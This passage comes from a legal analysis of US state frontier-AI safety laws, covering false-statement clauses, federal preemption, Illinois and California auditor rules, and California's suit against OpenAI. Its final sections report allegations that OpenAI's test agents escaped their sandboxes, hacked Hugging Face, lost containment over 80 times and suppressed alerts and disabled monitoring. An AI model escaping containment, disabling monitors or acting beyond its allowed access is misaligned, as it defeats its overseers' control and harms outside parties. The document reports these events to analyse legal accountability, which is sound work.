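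If California wins, it will have a useful precedent for treating a transparency report as commercial speech, and therefore for punishing a misleading one. The precedent would not settle whether these reports are commercial speech, because customers might compare models by their training data, but few choose a chatbot by whether it could help someone else make a pathogen. xAI argued in the lower court that customers do not care even about training data, according to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), an opinion piece that supports the law and compares the training data summaries to ingredient labels.

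If xAI wins, the false-statement clauses could still stand. A company's objection to revealing its data does not extend to a rule against lying about it. The trade secret argument hardly applies either, because a developer can withdraw a misleading claim instead of publishing the secret that would correct it. But a victory for xAI could weaken the clauses indirectly, because if courts also struck down the duty to publish safety reports, developers could avoid liability for false statements by publishing nothing.

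Two other Ninth Circuit decisions suggest that the duty to publish is the more vulnerable part of SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. Business groups also challenged California's climate disclosure laws as compelled speech. On 9 November 2026, the court allowed the state to require reports of emissions from companies' own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Developers will probably compare their assessments of catastrophic risk to the financial risk reports. The state could reply that a developer's report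 mostly describes tests the developer has already run.

xAI also sued Colorado on 9 April over a law against algorithmic discrimination. Besides free speech, it argued that the law regulates business outside the state, which the Constitution restricts, because it applied to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*). Developers could say the same about California and New York. However, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sales even though most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. Colorado replaced its law in May before any court ruled on xAI's claims.

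### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme's funding.

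An executive order cannot by itself void a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but a president's instructions to federal officials do not bind the states unless Congress or the Constitution gave the president the power to bind them. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), holding that Texas was not bound by President George W. Bush's instruction that state courts reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican nationals. An international court had ordered the reconsideration. The AI task force must persuade a judge that a state law is invalid, so its creation alone changes nothing for developers, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains.

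The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. According to an internal memo, the task force can challenge state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal (CBS News, *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*). The argument that state law conflicts with federal regulations would be weak against a false-statement clause. Federal law already prohibits deceptive business practices and lies to federal officials, so a developer can obey both sets of rules by telling the truth.

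The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, but it argued that the law required discrimination by race and sex, an argument unrelated to false safety statements. No Justice Department suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have become public by early December.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that state laws like Colorado's are invalid to the extent that they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to displace state law. Even if courts accepted the agency's view, it would do little to help a developer accused of deception, because preventing deception is part of the agency's own job.

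The administration has had more success with political pressure. Utah's HB 286 would have prohibited developers from making materially false or misleading statements about covered risks, according to the Utah Legislature. On 12 February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate after passing a House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

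### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can preempt the state clauses by passing a statute. It has not come close to passing either a broad or a narrow ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

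Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the preemption could cover the state laws on frontier developers. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the preemption.

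In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, independent audits or incident reports. The restriction has no end date.

California could argue that SB 53 is not "new" because it was already in force, or that a ban on lying is not an obligation to disclose anything. Both arguments look weak, because the bill would stop states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them, and it covers disclosures "to any State, member of the public, or other person". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says Section 9 is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. The section also has no exception for violations committed before the bill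 became law, so a court might have to decide whether a state could finish a case it had already begun.

The bill would replace the state clauses with a federal one that covers fewer statements but could carry larger penalties.

| | California's clause | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appears | Anywhere | Only in a transparency report |
| Subject | Catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also framework compliance | Everything the report must cover, including supported languages and intended uses |
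| Materiality | Required | Not required |
| Mental element | None, but a good-faith exception | Knowledge, with a good-faith exception |
| Who can owe a penalty | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |
| Who can sue | California's Attorney General | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in to receive developers' reports |

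The federal clause would not prohibit a press officer from carelessly writing in a transparency report that every outside biologist had found the model harmless, or a chief executive from knowingly making the same false claim on a podcast. The good-faith exception would add little, because a developer that knows its statement is inaccurate can rarely claim to have made it reasonably and in good faith.

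If a court decided that a knowingly false report violated the law for as long as it stayed online, the developer could owe up to $30 million after 30 days. The developer would argue that it broke the law only once, when it published the report. State attorneys general could also ask for an injunction. But if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to pause until the federal case ended. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore bring a weak case and settle it cheaply.

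The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will then control both houses. On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the original clause with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and the president could veto a bill that leaves strong state laws in place.

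A floor would make it difficult to decide whether California's false-statement clause is strict enough to survive. The clause covers more statements than the federal bill and does not require knowledge, but the federal bill would penalise smaller developers and might allow daily fines. If courts compared the clauses one rule at a time, California could still omit the knowledge requirement. If they compared whole statutes, California might lose the clause because another part of SB 53 was weaker than its federal equivalent. Trahan has not released the full text, so it is not clear which comparison she intends.

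The two sides still disagree about whether states should go further than Congress. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, called for one national standard. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

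### The state laws that would probably remain

The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. California could still use its Unfair Competition Law against business practices likely to deceive the public, though it could no longer treat a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. California's False Advertising Law also prohibits sellers from promoting goods or services with statements they know, or should know with reasonable care, are untrue or misleading. Both laws normally carry a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 per violation.

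New York would keep its bans on deceptive business practices and false advertising (General Business Law sections 349 and 350). Violations carry penalties of up to $5,000 each, and the Attorney General need not prove intent. She could also use the Martin Act, the state's securities fraud law, if a developer made a false safety claim while selling shares. In both states, people who lost money because they relied on a lie could still sue for fraud.

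These laws would apply if a company falsely told hospitals on a sales page that outside experts had tested a model. They would be much less useful against a false safety framework that no customer read, or a false report to a regulator.

States might also have trouble getting court orders that require disclosure under these laws. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace any state "order, or other requirement" that newly requires developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that this includes an order to publish its missing test results, even if the state had won under an ordinary consumer law. The state could more easily defend a penalty for the original deception, since a penalty would not require the developer to disclose anything new.

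## Illinois and California, July to September 2026: outside auditors as a check on developers' statements

A ban on false statements does little if nobody outside the company can compare a statement with the facts. In the running example, anyone can read the developer's claim about outside biologists, but the developer holds the fourth biologist's report. Illinois has tried to address this by requiring yearly audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. California passed two laws about the auditors in September. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

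### The false-statement clause in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July.

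Section 10(f) of the enrolled text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's two bans on a "materially false or misleading statement", one about catastrophic risk and one about framework compliance. The state need not prove knowledge or intent, and the good-faith exception is the same as California's. The maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California and New York, only large frontier developers can face these penalties and only the Attorney General can sue.

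Illinois also copied New York's fine of $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information in a developer's registration, but it requires developers to renew the registration every year instead of every two.

Some smaller differences should make false statements easier to catch in Illinois. Developers must send incident reports to the Attorney General as well as to the state's emergency management agency, so the official who can sue sees them directly. Large developers must publish the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Unlike New York's Act, the Illinois law also protects employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents when they report violations.

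The clause takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before Illinois requires anyone to have a framework. The rule against lying about framework compliance should still apply during that year, because the Act defines a framework by its contents, not by the law that requires it. A framework that a developer published for California would therefore count.

As of early December 2026, no fourth state appears to have enacted a frontier AI law with such a clause. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), last updated in late October, lists frontier AI laws only in California, New York and Illinois.

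### What auditors in Illinois will examine

A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Section 10 contains the false-statement clause as well as the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. An auditor therefore has to consider whether the company's statements about catastrophic risk were true, as well as whether it published the required documents. Auditors will probably check only a sample of statements, since they need only report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe material deviations. Incident reports come under a different section, so the compulsory audit does not cover their accuracy.

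The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. The developer can impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on its premises or forbidding notes or copies. The Act does not expressly give auditors access to the model, and does not require them to repeat any test. Auditors could confirm, for example, that biologists tested the model in March and that the system card reports the results correctly, but they might not learn whether the tests were any good.

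The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and the reason for it;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority;
- how the auditor carried out the audit and what kinds of information it reviewed;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest they have.

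The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer writes the summary and could use it to mislead, but anyone can compare it with the redacted report. A summary that omitted a serious deviation from the framework could also violate the false-statement clause.

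*Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (National Law Review, 2026) says the state receives the full reports, but the enrolled text allows redactions even when officials ask for access. The text also exempts any unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, presumably by subpoena.

A large developer that doesn't get an audit can owe the same penalties as one that makes a false statement. The Act is less clear about a developer that hires an auditor but hides documents from it. The penalty section does not list withholding documents, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without the required access was not the audit the Act requires. Lying to the auditor is easier to punish because the false-statement clause does not specify who must receive the statement. A developer that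 falsely told its auditor that only three biologists had tested the model would have made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. MLex (2026) linked them to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside computer systems. Neither law requires a frontier developer to be audited.

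SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for granting the status and the procedures for withdrawing it. When deciding whether to withdraw the status, the agency must consider material misrepresentations in an organisation's application or audit reports, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

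AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without joining a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must give the client a signed and dated report that describes any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. They must also keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years. AB 1405 sets no fine, but an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to correct the violation, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General.

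| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must large frontier developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| What happens to an auditor that signs a false report? | The Act sets no penalty | It can lose its official status | It can lose its registration and face referral to the Attorney General |
| Does the law penalise a developer that lies to an auditor? | Yes, if the lie concerns catastrophic risk or the framework | No | No |

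California could still penalise a large developer for lying to an auditor, but only under SB 53's false-statement clause.

AB 1405 will matter most when another law requires an audit or a company chooses to buy one. One such law, also signed in September, requires chatbot developers to undergo independent audits of their compliance with child safety rules, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A frontier developer might also ask one firm to check its framework against both Illinois and California law, since the two Acts require nearly the same framework. From 2029, that firm would need to register in California.

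### How an audit could produce evidence

Suppose that in 2028 an engineer tells a journalist that a developer "buried a bad result" before releasing a model. An Attorney General could not win a case with that remark alone, because it does not identify a statement, a test or a date.

An auditor could supply all three. Illinois requires developers to state in their transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved, so the auditor would have reason to compare the system card with the developer's contracts and invoices. If four biologists sent invoices and the card described three results, the auditor would ask for the fourth. The fourth biologist's report might be dated 3 March, and the test log might show which version of the model they used. If the approval record showed that the press officer published the card on 20 March without consulting the testing team, the state would also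 have evidence that the statement was not "reasonable under the circumstances".

The auditor's finding would also help show materiality, because the report must describe material deviations. The report must give the reason for each deviation too, so the auditor will normally ask the developer to explain. If the developer told the auditor in 2028 that it had left out the fourth result to save space, it could hardly claim in court in 2029 that it had never received the result.

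The published version may leave out the details that matter, but developers must describe what they removed and why. Even if a passage about outside testing is heavily redacted, the Attorney General would at least know which documents to subpoena. Officials in California and New York can read the same report on the developer's website, so Illinois's audits could lead to cases in all three states.

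An audit report is an out-of-court statement, so a judge might not accept it as proof of its contents unless the auditor testified or the state produced the underlying records. Those records might no longer exist, because Illinois requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years but has no similar rule for test logs. If the developer did not let the auditor make copies, the auditor's memory might be the only evidence besides the report.

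A yearly audit may also come too late for California to sue for penalties over a false or misleading statement, if the state's one-year limit on such suits runs from the date of the statement. Illinois generally allows two years.

### How an audit could help the developer

A developer accused of making a false statement could show the court a favourable audit. If an honest executive wrote "we follow our safety framework" after an independent expert had examined the records and agreed, the executive would have a strong argument that the statement was reasonable. The state might then lose a case it would have won against a developer that had never asked anyone to check.

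The defence should depend on what the audit covered and when the developer received the report. A developer could not have relied on a report it received in June when it made a claim in April. An audit of one model provides little evidence about the next, and developers release models more often than once a year. The defence should also fail if the developer kept the relevant facts from the auditor, because relying on an auditor it has misled is neither honest nor reasonable.

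Securities law treats a similar problem more strictly. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, directors and underwriters sued over false accounts in a share offering can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably relied on the auditor. The company that issued the shares does not have this defense, presumably because the accounts describe its own affairs. The state AI laws offer their good-faith exception to developers, even though developers are also describing their own affairs.

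California's legislators considered giving audits more weight than they finally did. An early version of SB 813 would have created a presumption that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Plaintiffs would have had to rebut that presumption in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. This rule does not directly govern suits over false statements, which need not involve harm, but a court would probably take the same approach to them.

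Audits will probably help the state more than they hurt it. They help the state most when a claim contradicts a record, the kind of falsehood outsiders are now least likely to find. A developer benefits most when its claim was a judgement that an informed expert shared, and the good-faith exception exists to protect such claims.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

This check depends on auditors reporting what they find. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the next year if it disliked the report, and other firms hoping for the work would notice.

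An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that auditors' dependence on their clients is a serious problem. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. An auditor's judgements about an AI developer are harder to recheck than pollution readings, so pressure to please the client could distort audits more.

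Illinois adopted none of these three reforms. California's register will impose somewhat stricter rules on the auditors it covers. They cannot audit their own work, and they cannot assign anyone to an audit who, as the client's employee, had material responsibility for its subject in the preceding 12 months. AB 1405 also protects auditors' employees who report misconduct to the state. However, legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version would have barred this for 12 months after an audit, while the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

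## The first allegations, February to December 2026: the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and California's suit against OpenAI

Until Illinois requires its first audits in 2028, outsiders who doubt a developer's safety claims can compare its published documents with one another, and Attorneys General can demand the unpublished ones. A watchdog group used OpenAI's published documents to challenge its claims within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. California demanded unpublished documents from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, and sued when it found the replies inadequate.

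### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company classifies and limits dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

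Nolan reports that the framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the system card published with the model. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which test for it indirectly, and that internal experts had confirmed this. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance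 with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without human help.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December, it appears to have taken no public action over this release. If California's one-year limit on suits for penalties applies and runs from the release, the state has until early February 2027 to sue.

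### Proving a breach of an ambiguous framework

The parties disagree about what the framework means and about what the model could do. How much the model's capabilities matter depends largely on the framework's meaning.

| | If high cybersecurity risk alone triggers the safeguards | If the model must also have long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI break its framework? | Yes, if the safeguards were missing | Only if the safeguards were missing and the model had that autonomy |
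| Was its claim of compliance false? | Yes, if the safeguards were missing | Only if it broke the framework or misdescribed its tests |
| What evidence would the state need? | Records of which safeguards were running | The test results and the experts' reasoning as well |
| What is OpenAI's best defence? | It read its own text honestly and reasonably | No accepted test contradicts its proxies |

Ambiguity makes it harder to prove either a breach of the framework or a false statement about following it, because the state must first persuade a court to adopt the stricter reading. Even if it succeeds, OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exception against the false-statement claim by pleading that it had honestly and reasonably read the framework the other way. The exception does not excuse breaking the framework, so an Attorney General with this evidence would probably rely mainly on the breach.

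Contract law suggests how a court might resolve the ambiguity. Section 1654 of California's Civil Code requires courts to interpret an uncertain contract against the party that caused the uncertainty, if other rules do not settle the meaning. A framework is not a contract, but the developer wrote all of it and the public could not negotiate it. OpenAI could answer that courts read unclear penal laws narrowly so that people know what the law forbids. That argument is weaker for a company that wrote the unclear text itself.

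OpenAI's good faith would depend partly on when it adopted the narrower reading. It published that reading with the model, which is better evidence of honesty than an explanation offered only after an accusation. If staff had read the framework narrowly for a year, the exception would probably protect the company. But if emails from January were to show engineers building the safeguards because they thought the framework required them, a narrower reading that first appeared when the release was due would look like an excuse. An outsider with only the framework and the system card cannot tell when OpenAI adopted the narrower reading.

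OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending its framework. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out to Nolan that SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it "as needed". The state could argue that adding a condition in a system card was itself a material change, which OpenAI had to publish and justify as a new version of the framework. OpenAI would say it only explained the framework's existing text.

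The spokesperson's wording would also make the claim about autonomy hard to disprove. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) states flatly that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement", but the spokesperson said only that the model had not *demonstrated* long-range autonomy. If the model later worked alone for a week, that would contradict a claim that it lacked the ability, but not a claim about its test results. OpenAI has also acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so the state could hardly accuse it of concealing that weakness. The predecessor's benchmark results suggest that the proxies may have been too lenient, but those results would prove a breach only if the framework measures autonomy in a similar way.

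### From the Hugging Face incident to a lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter in which officials from several states complained that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He had negotiated safety commitments with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. Their binding agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

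Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* dates his announcement to Wednesday 30 September, while Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, dates it to Thursday 1 October. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at the company, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information.

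On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first filed by a state over the cyberattacks. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI under other laws over alleged harm to ChatGPT users.

### The assurances that California calls misleading

The state's main allegation about OpenAI's statements is that the company promised the public safe testing while knowing, or having reason to know, that its testing was unsafe. The table pairs four assurances described in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* with the allegations most relevant to each. The allegation about disabled monitoring comes from the Associated Press account of the complaint. The last column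 is an assessment of what the state would still have to establish.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the state alleges against it | What would still need proof |
|---|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks before the July attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped; it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face | When it gave the assurance, and who had seen the signs |
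| It monitored its models robustly | In October it reported that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Whether this weakness already existed when it made the claim |
| Its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were strong enough to contain the models | Hundreds of agents reached the internet, and OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | How many of these losses came before the claim |
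| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, and broke its own internal policies | Which policies it broke, and whether readers thought the safeguards covered unreleased models |

Dates matter in every row because a weakness discovered in October does not by itself show that a statement made in May was false. The state's best evidence of earlier problems may be an incident in June, when OpenAI's models allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites. If OpenAI knew of that incident and kept assuring the public that its sandboxes contained its models, those assurances would be much harder to defend.

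The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two situations. If employees saw the warning signs and ignored them, a later promise of constant oversight would be hard to call honest. If they missed the signs, OpenAI may have believed the promise, but SB 53 would excuse it only if the company had reasonable grounds for claiming constant oversight.

OpenAI gave the Attorney General's office the figure of more than 80 losses of control. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been brief lapses that harmed nobody. A court cannot tell whether such failures were common or rare without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Even a rare failure would contradict a promise that the sandbox could not fail, but might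 not contradict a promise of "robust" monitoring.

### The three limbs of the Unfair Competition Law

California brings two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and one for public nuisance. The UCL prohibits three kinds of business practice, usually called its limbs, and the state needs to prove only one.

- An *unlawful* practice breaks some other law. The California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and makes them separately punishable.
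- An *unfair* practice need not break another law. Courts disagree about the test in consumer cases: some weigh the harm against the practice's usefulness, while others ask whether it offends a policy already set out in legislation.
- A *fraudulent* practice is one likely to deceive members of the public.

The fraudulent limb is the closest to a false-statement provision, but it requires much less proof than ordinary fraud. The Attorney General does not have to show that OpenAI knew its statements were misleading, or that anyone believed them or lost money. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a California appeals court asked whether a significant portion of the public, or of the consumers the statement targeted, could be misled while acting reasonably. A literally true statement can still count as misleading under this test if it leaves a false impression.

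OpenAI's most likely defence is that its assurances were too vague to deceive anyone. Courts often treat general praise such as "robust" or "appropriate" as puffery, sales talk that reasonable people do not take as fact. "Constant oversight" is more specific, because the state could disprove it by showing that nobody was watching the tests. The state will need the exact words and their context, since a qualification in the next sentence could change how a reasonable reader understood them.

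OpenAI could also argue that people choosing a chatbot do not care how the company isolates its experiments. That argument would be more persuasive about a person who uses ChatGPT to plan meals than about a hospital deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its records. The state alleges that the statements misled both customers and the wider public.

The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. Under California law, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, IBTimes UK reports. Statements could still serve as evidence. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing its dangers. The state cites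 OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, to argue that the company could foresee the July attack.

### Whether SB 53 is part of the case

California does not appear to have sued directly under SB 53. The caption on the complaint's first page cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against nuisances. Bonta's office has listed more specific laws in other captions. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025) against Sling TV cites the state's consumer privacy law and the UCL. The office's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* against Hyundai and Kia adds the False Advertising Law. The OpenAI caption omits that law too, although the case concerns public assurances.

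The state could still rely on SB 53 through the UCL's unlawful prong, because a caption need not list every law a defendant allegedly broke. Neither the complaint's opening paragraphs nor the accounts by Reuters, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK mention SB 53, so it is unclear whether the state does so. If it does, it could recover the UCL's penalties for a breach of SB 53, but it would need to bring a claim under SB 53 itself to recover that Act's larger penalties.

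| | SB 53's false-statement clause | The UCL's fraudulent limb |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the statement | Catastrophic risk, or compliance with a framework | Anything connected with a business practice |
| Test | Materially false or misleading | Likely to deceive members of the public |
| Good-faith exception | Yes | No, though willfulness affects the penalty |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation |
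| Court orders | Not mentioned | Injunctions and restitution |
| Time to sue | Perhaps one year | Four years |
| Statements made before 2026 | Not covered | Covered, within the time limit |

Bonta does not appear to have explained his choice publicly, so the reasons that follow are inferences. One is that the state does not have to argue about catastrophic risk under the UCL. Under SB 53, it would have to connect OpenAI's assurances with harm on a far larger scale than the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody. It might succeed, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade control.

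SB 53's good-faith exception gives the state another reason to prefer the UCL. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that its security staff reasonably believed the sandbox would hold. Under the UCL, evidence of that belief might reduce the penalty but would not defeat the claim.

Bonta may also care more about changing OpenAI's testing than punishing its statements. SB 53 contains no general duty to test models safely, and its penalty section does not mention injunctions. A general statute gives OpenAI fewer grounds for a constitutional challenge to the state's AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would also leave such a statute in place.

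Bonta could later add a claim under SB 53 if OpenAI's documents show that it clearly lied about catastrophic risk or its framework, since California courts readily let parties amend their complaints. If the new claim arose from the same general facts, a court would normally treat it as filed on 16 November 2026, which would reduce the risk that a one-year time limit would bar it.

### What California could win

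The state asks for a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation it proves. One violation by both named defendants would cost them at most $5,000. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

The total could be far higher if the court counted violations by the number of people the false claims reached, as the California Supreme Court did in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about encyclopedia salesmen. For a statement read by a million people, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Judges can also choose a more modest measure. In a case against the online retailer Overstock, which an appeals court decided in 2017, the trial judge counted the days on which the company had used misleading price comparisons and imposed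 about $6.8 million in penalties. At $2,500 a day, a year of misleading assurances would cost each defendant at most $912,500.

The judge must also consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was willful, and what assets the defendant has. OpenAI's knowledge is therefore relevant to the amount of the penalty, even though the state can prove a violation without proving knowledge.

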